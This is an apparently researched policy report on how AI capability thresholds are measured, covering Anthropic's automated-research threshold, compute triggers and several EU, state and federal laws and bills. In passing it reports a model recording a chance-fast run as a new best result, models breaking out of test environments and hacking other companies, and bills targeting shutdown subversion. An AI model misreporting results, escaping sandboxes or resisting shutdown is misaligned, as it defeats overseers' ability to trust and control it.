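Redwood Research also doubts that the gain was fourfold. Its best guess for L was about 1.55, which makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast, so by Redwood's figures Anthropic's verdict was right. It criticized Anthropic for publishing a dramatic number without explaining what employees were asked or how seriously to take the answers. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses, which is weak support for a number that a safety decision partly rests on.

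Anthropic followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified.

Anthropic says its main reason was that its staff used Mythos Preview every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. The company also published examples of the model's failures. In one, when asked to make a program faster, the model reran the same code in most of about 160 extra experiments and recorded a run that was fast by chance as a new best result.

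Outside testers saw more promise in Mythos Preview. When they gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### After the bend

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, followed the earlier trend. It scored 1.0 point above a line fitted to models up to Opus 4.6, which is within the usual error. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above it, was about five months ahead.

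This makes a lasting acceleration look only slightly less likely. Opus 4.7 came out too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to it. It also scored lower than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier either. The slope calculation excludes any model that doesn't set a new high, so a company could release several such models without changing the measured trend.

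Later system cards still include the index, alongside other evidence. Anthropic lists a section on the index's trajectory in the Opus 5 card, followed by one on internal measures. By September, Anthropic had reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI and that Opus 5.5 remained far from replacing its researchers.

Anthropic also made the threshold more specific in July. It now requires progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect, and twice as fast as the best pace the company had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain from larger training runs and better methods combined. A year at double the pace contains two normal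 years of progress, so it brings an 81-fold gain.

If overall progress stays steady or slows, the threshold is not met, even if progress would be much slower without AI. Anthropic argues that such a trend may continue instead of accelerating. It can continue only while other sources of progress shrink as fast as AI's contribution grows. During that time the index would show a straight line, and a regulator who saw only the index would not know how much of the research AI was doing.

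The dispute over Mythos 5.2 involves this gap. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disagrees with the company's decision that the threshold still did not apply. If the estimate covers only research, and research makes up two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, a factor of 1.9 makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast, and a factor of 3 makes it 2.3 times as fast. That range includes a doubling relative to progress without AI, but Anthropic's threshold is defined relative to past rates of progress.

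Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold is "highly capable". If Anthropic redacts important parts of a published risk report on such a model, it must have an outside organization review the full version. Its promises to delay development in some circumstances also apply only to highly capable models. If Anthropic decides that a model has not crossed the threshold, these duties don't apply, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can still request a review.

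### Using compute to decide when to test

Early policies used training compute more modestly, to schedule tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a new round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months of improvements from fine-tuning. Effective compute adjusts the number of training operations for better training methods. In October 2024 the company extended the three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic reports that it had missed one deadline by three days.

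In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. In its own first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Both companies had dropped these multiples by 2025.

Anthropic's original tests also had to show that a model below a threshold would stay below it even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. This margin was meant to ensure that the next test, due after a fourfold increase, would come before a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic found that it could not predict abilities well enough to establish the margin, and its tests in one field were not designed to do so. The 2024 policy replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates.

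A schedule based on effective compute requires more frequent testing when progress speeds up, whereas a calendar deadline does not. At the policy's example rate of ninefold a year, effective compute grows fourfold in about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first. At the doubled pace of 81-fold a year, it grows fourfold in 3.8 months, so the company would have to test more often just when a feedback loop might be starting. But the schedule requires an estimate of effective compute, which only the company can make and which depends on the difficult choice of a performance measure.

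The current policy does not define any threshold as a multiple of compute. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those already analyzed. A rule about releases is harder to apply to models used only inside the company. For example, Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the system card appeared. For internal models, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

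## Triggers in laws and bills

Anthropic rewrote its weapons threshold within weeks of finding the old wording unsatisfactory. A legislature can rarely act that fast, and its wording has to bind companies that dispute the result. Most lawmakers have therefore relied on quantities that a developer can calculate or an accountant can check, chiefly training compute and revenue. Laws and bills that refer to capability itself include much less detail on how to measure it.

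### The EU's capability test and its compute shortcut

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if an evaluation with suitable tools, such as benchmarks, shows that it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, though its provider can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model that it finds equivalent in capability or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

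The EU AI Act's legal definition covers capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, repeats this definition. The Act names no benchmark or score for applying it, so a regulator has to decide how many models count as the most advanced, how close a score must be to match theirs, and whether a model must match them in general or only in one field. For example, Claude Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index but falls far short of it at completing exploits.

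Under the same recital, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute was a better predictor when lawmakers drafted the Act than it is now, because reasoning training can add a lot of ability with little extra compute.

For designations, the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
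- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end-users

Business reach is the only criterion in the annex with a numerical cut-off. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Commission presumes that it has a high impact on the market. The annex gives no weights for combining the criteria, so two officials with the same figures could reach different decisions. The Commission can therefore catch a dangerous model that used little compute, but developers can't calculate in advance whether it will catch theirs. The list doesn't mention cyberattacks or weapons. It gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output, but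 a model that handles nothing else would probably not count as general-purpose.

### When the frontier moves and the model does not

A definition that compares a model with its rivals can release the model from duties even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the Commission used a capability index and treated every model within 10 points of the leader as a match. A model that tied with the leader on release day would count as having high-impact capabilities. If the leading score then rose by 15 points a year, roughly the pace of Anthropic's models before Mythos Preview, the model would fall outside the definition after eight months, even though it could still break into the same networks as before.

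The duties would not end automatically. A model above 10^25 FLOP stays under the presumption, and the provider of a designated model has to ask the Commission to reassess it. The effect would be clearer for a second company that reaches the same ability a year later. No presumption would apply unless its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and even then the company could try to rebut the presumption by showing how far the model trails the leaders.

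The Act's definition of systemic risk adds to the problem because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Once dozens of models can carry out a given attack, a provider could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced ones, even though more people can now launch the attack.

Leaving such models unrestricted can be reasonable if attackers already have access to many equally good tools, because restricting one more prevents little harm and defenders have had time to prepare. But if every leading company filters out requests for help with cyberattacks, the first unfiltered model of the same strength adds a great deal of danger, even if it is far behind the frontier.

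According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model expected to match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. Because the comparison was fixed to 2024, a model with that performance would stay in scope even if better training methods allowed developers to train it with less compute. However, the regulator would have to choose the tests for the comparison, and the number of covered models would keep growing. California's governor vetoed a later version of the bill.

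### The EU threshold after the 2026 amendments

In February 2026, an internal Commission note prioritized reviewing the compute threshold and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order makes sense if the main concern is having too many models to supervise, but the criteria matter more for finding a dangerous model below the threshold.

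The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 8, then amended the Act to simplify how several of its rules apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, describes changes to the treatment of AI in machinery, for example. Article 51 and Annex XIII still had their original wording in November. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers the main law gives it, but it had not done so by then.

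The Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market since August 2 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year is right, each staff member would have about two models to examine, in addition to any work to find dangerous models below that threshold.

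### 10^26 operations in California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for many uses) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and other material changes. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Every frontier developer must publish information about new models and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework.

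New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead measured a developer's size by its total compute costs, with a threshold of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, which narrows a gap in the EU's counting rules. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws by their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

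These laws use compute and revenue to decide which companies they cover, but let those companies set their own capability thresholds. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must publish its measure and follow it, but companies can use different measures, and a developer that sets its threshold too high can still comply fully.

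Even the harm itself is hard to measure against a fixed threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both state laws define catastrophic risk through deaths, injuries or damage from a "single incident". A model that helped criminals carry out 1,000 separate attacks, each causing $10 million in damage, would contribute to $10 billion in damage, but each attack would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. Prosecutors and companies could argue about whether a coordinated campaign was one incident or many.

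South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. Under the decree, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. The condition about effects ties the rule more closely to danger than compute alone would. But because a system must meet all the conditions, that condition can exclude systems above 10^26 FLOP but can't bring in any below it.

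The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the first real-world example of a compute threshold. The order required only reporting, but later bills attached audits and deployment bans to the same number.

Lawmakers have also chosen very different ways to update the compute threshold. SB 1047 would have let a new state agency set it from 2027, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under a 2025 Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. When the compute needed for a given ability falls by half every eight months or faster, waiting two years for Congress to act could leave the threshold at least eight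 times too high.

### The federal bills of late 2026

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, also starts at 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, measured with affiliates over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
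| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on new models and incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework and yearly audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

A company has to pass both financial tests to move up a tier. A research company that had spent $5 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, whatever its models could do. Well-funded startups with no product yet could fit this description.

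The July text allowed a new Under Secretary of Commerce to "increase" the compute and financial thresholds by rule, but not to lower them. The official could therefore exempt small companies as large training runs became common, but couldn't cover a model that needed less compute because methods had improved. Emergency orders couldn't cover such a model either, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk only if it was a frontier model, which by definition takes 10^26 operations to train.

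Trahan has since revised the bill, and two others have joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ more over who does the measuring:

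| Rule | What somebody has to judge | Who would judge it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether a model matches the most advanced ones | The provider first, then the Commission |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk | The developer, by its own published thresholds |
| FRONTIER | Whether a model is too dangerous to develop or use | Independent verifiers, then the Commerce Department |
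| MONITOR | Whether an advanced model may be released | Independent verifiers, with government approval |
| SAFE AI | Whether a model meets government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |

Independent verifiers remove the most obvious conflict of interest, that of a developer grading itself. But a developer that chooses and pays its verifier may prefer a lenient one, so the July bill required verifiers to be licensed and ordered yearly reports on their independence. The standard it set for verifiers was that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. No benchmark measures either, so a verifier would have to estimate both.

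Government evaluators would need money and skilled staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, has $15 million in appropriated funds. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to authorize $100 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement has force only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

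The SAFE AI Act contains the hardest measurement task of the three. CAISI could require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit the inputs to development. Enforcing a limit on growth requires a scale that measures growth consistently. Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration more than doubled with a different breakpoint, and a company facing a legal limit would choose the breakpoint that gave the lower figure. Inputs such as chip hours would be easier to check, but better methods could still speed up progress even if those inputs were fixed.

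Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Any number that Congress wrote into the bill today would be based on much weaker models than those available when it took effect.

Alternatively, the government could write the list of hazard levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, says AI has "no common measuring stick" and calls for federal agencies and national laboratories to publish one within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It models the scale on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and a list can assign each known virus to a biosafety level, but an AI hazard scale would have to rest on tests whose results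 depend on how testers elicit a model's capabilities.

### Defining superintelligence in order to ban it

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level department would enforce the ban, with advice from a board of experts.

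The first definition does not specify which humans to compare the model with or how many domains are enough. An uneven model such as GPT-5 would pass or fail depending on which domains the tester chose. The cut-off would also be very different for the median adult than for the best specialist. The phrase "easily modified" makes testing harder because the tester has to examine versions of the model that do not exist yet. Whether a modification is easy also depends on who makes it. For example, a large company can easily add reasoning training that most of its customers could not add themselves.

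Nobody can safely test directly whether an AI system meets the second definition. A department could test parts of the ability, such as whether the system can resist shutdown, copy itself or break into computers, and would then have to judge whether those parts together posed a threat to humanity.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. Sanders and Casar's summary gives two examples of dangerous capabilities that the department would require developers to remove: subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. Traits like these make better triggers than superintelligence because a tester can order a shutdown in a simulation and record what happens. But they may also cover existing models. Rep. Sara Jacobs notes in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer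 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. The bill would ban some current models if it covers the mere ability to do this. If it covers only a tendency to do it without instructions, enforcing it would require a way to measure that tendency in models that may recognize tests.

The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Penalties this severe require a precise measure, but the proposed definitions are among the least precise in any of these bills. Supporters could answer that if the danger is human extinction, missing one superintelligent system would be worse than wrongly banning many models. That argument supports setting the threshold well below the level considered dangerous, but developers would still need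 to know where the threshold is.

### Officials' judgment in place of a measure

The US government already restricts models without using a statutory threshold. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. Companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

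The same article reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the current approach into law.

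Officials who can name a model directly don't have to wait for a compute count or a benchmark. They can use classified information, respond within days, and consider how a company plans to release the model. A developer also can't train a model to score just below an unpublished cut-off.

It can't plan for one either. Outsiders can't check whether the government would treat equally capable models from different companies alike, or what had changed about Anthropic's models in the 19 days before it restored them. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The government might spare a favored company a restriction that it would impose on a critic, and the public would have no measurement to show this.

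The EU's power to designate is also discretionary, but the Commission must consider listed criteria, and a provider can ask for a reassessment. The July FRONTIER text went further for emergency orders. It would have required the Secretary to make a written finding, state the conditions for lifting the order and justify it at a hearing, with review by a court. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days. These procedures give a company something specific to dispute, but they do not make the underlying judgment more accurate.

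### Requiring both triggers, or either one

Lawmakers often combine triggers, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" matters a great deal. Suppose 20 of 200 models are dangerous. Each of two measures flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 20 | Harmless models captured, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
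| One measure alone | 16 | 18 |
| Both measures required | 13 | 2 |
| Either measure enough | 19 | 34 |

If only models above a compute threshold take the capability tests, the duties that follow the tests apply only to models that meet both triggers, as under the "both" rule. This filter cuts the number of models to test from 200 to 34 in this example, but any dangerous model it misses goes untested. Real measures also share some errors, which reduces the gain from combining them.

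The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill, covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cyber capabilities. Naming those fields was apparently meant to catch specialized models, but the compute test applied to them too, so a hacking model trained with a tenth of that amount would not have been covered.

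Lowering the compute cut-off is a simpler way to miss fewer models. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 sets it at 10^25 FLOP, and the investor David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The forecasts for the EU's identical threshold give his objection some support. But a bill's burden also depends on the duties it imposes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act despite its lower cut-off.

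Revenue and spending show which companies can afford audits, and accountants already check both figures. A California committee added a $100 million revenue test to a draft of SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to the California State Assembly. Neither figure reveals much about danger, so they are better suited to deciding how much paperwork a company must do than whether it must secure a dangerous model.

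Another problem with a training-cost threshold is that the amount of compute it corresponds to rises as chips improve. For a training run to count, SB 1047 required it to cost more than $100 million as well as exceed the compute threshold. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. With operations per dollar doubling every 2.1 years, it would buy twice as much by 2026. The bill used the market price of rented computing, at which $100 million would buy fewer operations, but the compute needed to reach the cost threshold would have risen in the same way.

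The number of users is more directly related to harm, since it affects how many people could attempt an attack. Online services can also count their users easily. But a regulator learns the number only after release, a model that anyone can download has no register of users, and a single skilled group may be enough for a serious attack. User numbers are more informative about harms that grow with everyday use, such as bad medical advice, than about weapons.

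Work for the Joint Research Centre points to another combination, a capability trigger plus safety benchmarks. A capable model that readily helps with attacks would face stricter duties than an equally capable one that refuses. This approach suits models that people use through a company's own service. A good safety score would not justify relaxing security around the model's files, though, because a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing.

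### An efficient cyberattack model under each regime

A hypothetical model is released in December 2026. Its developer used 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than the EU's threshold, and trained it intensively to find and exploit software flaws. It does about as well as Mythos 5 on those tasks but is well behind the leading models on general benchmarks. The company earned $60 million last year, has spent $900 million on AI development in three years, and has 3,000 business customers in the EU.

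| Regime | Does a published trigger cover the model? | What else could reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No presumption of systemic risk | Designation by the Commission |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No, below 10^26 | A change in the law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No, below 10^26 | A change in the decree |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No, below 10^26 | A change in the law |
| SB 1047, early version | Probably, by matching 2024 performance | |
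| US export controls | No published capability trigger | A decision by officials |

The company would still have the EU's ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. To impose the stricter duties, the Commission would first have to learn how good the model is at cyberattack. It would then have to argue that strength in one field makes the model equivalent to the most advanced models, although its general scores are lower and it has too few business users for the presumption of reach. The Commission could make that case, because Annex XIII lets it rely on cyber evaluations and the model's autonomy, but doing so would probably take longer than the attacker needs.

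The early SB 1047 rule covers the model because of its fixed date. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, matching a 10^26 FLOP model from mid-2024 takes only about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP two and a half years later. However, this comparison uses performance at predicting text, so a model that spent much of its training on hacking might score just too low on general tests to be covered.

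The outcome under the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts depends on which models they require evaluators to examine. If they set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as the July FRONTIER text did, SAFE AI's evaluators would never enter this company's offices. The superintelligence ban would probably not treat such a narrow model as superintelligent, but its rules on dangerous capabilities could apply to unauthorized cyberattacks.

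Even with $10 billion in revenue, the company would still owe nothing under SB 53, because the law considers a developer's revenue only if its model meets the compute threshold. A third more training compute would bring the model under the EU's presumption, while reaching the American and Korean thresholds would take more than 13 times its current compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, courts could consider compute even without a statutory threshold, as one sign of whether a developer should have foreseen harm. In this case, the low figure would help the developer, even if its own tests had shown what the model could do.

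Adding a capability trigger as an alternative to the compute trigger would close this gap. For example, a law could cover any model that was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or that completes a named simulated attack on a company network. Models below the compute threshold would need to be tested, so the law would also need a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, above which every developer had to run that one test and keep a full record of the model's attempts.
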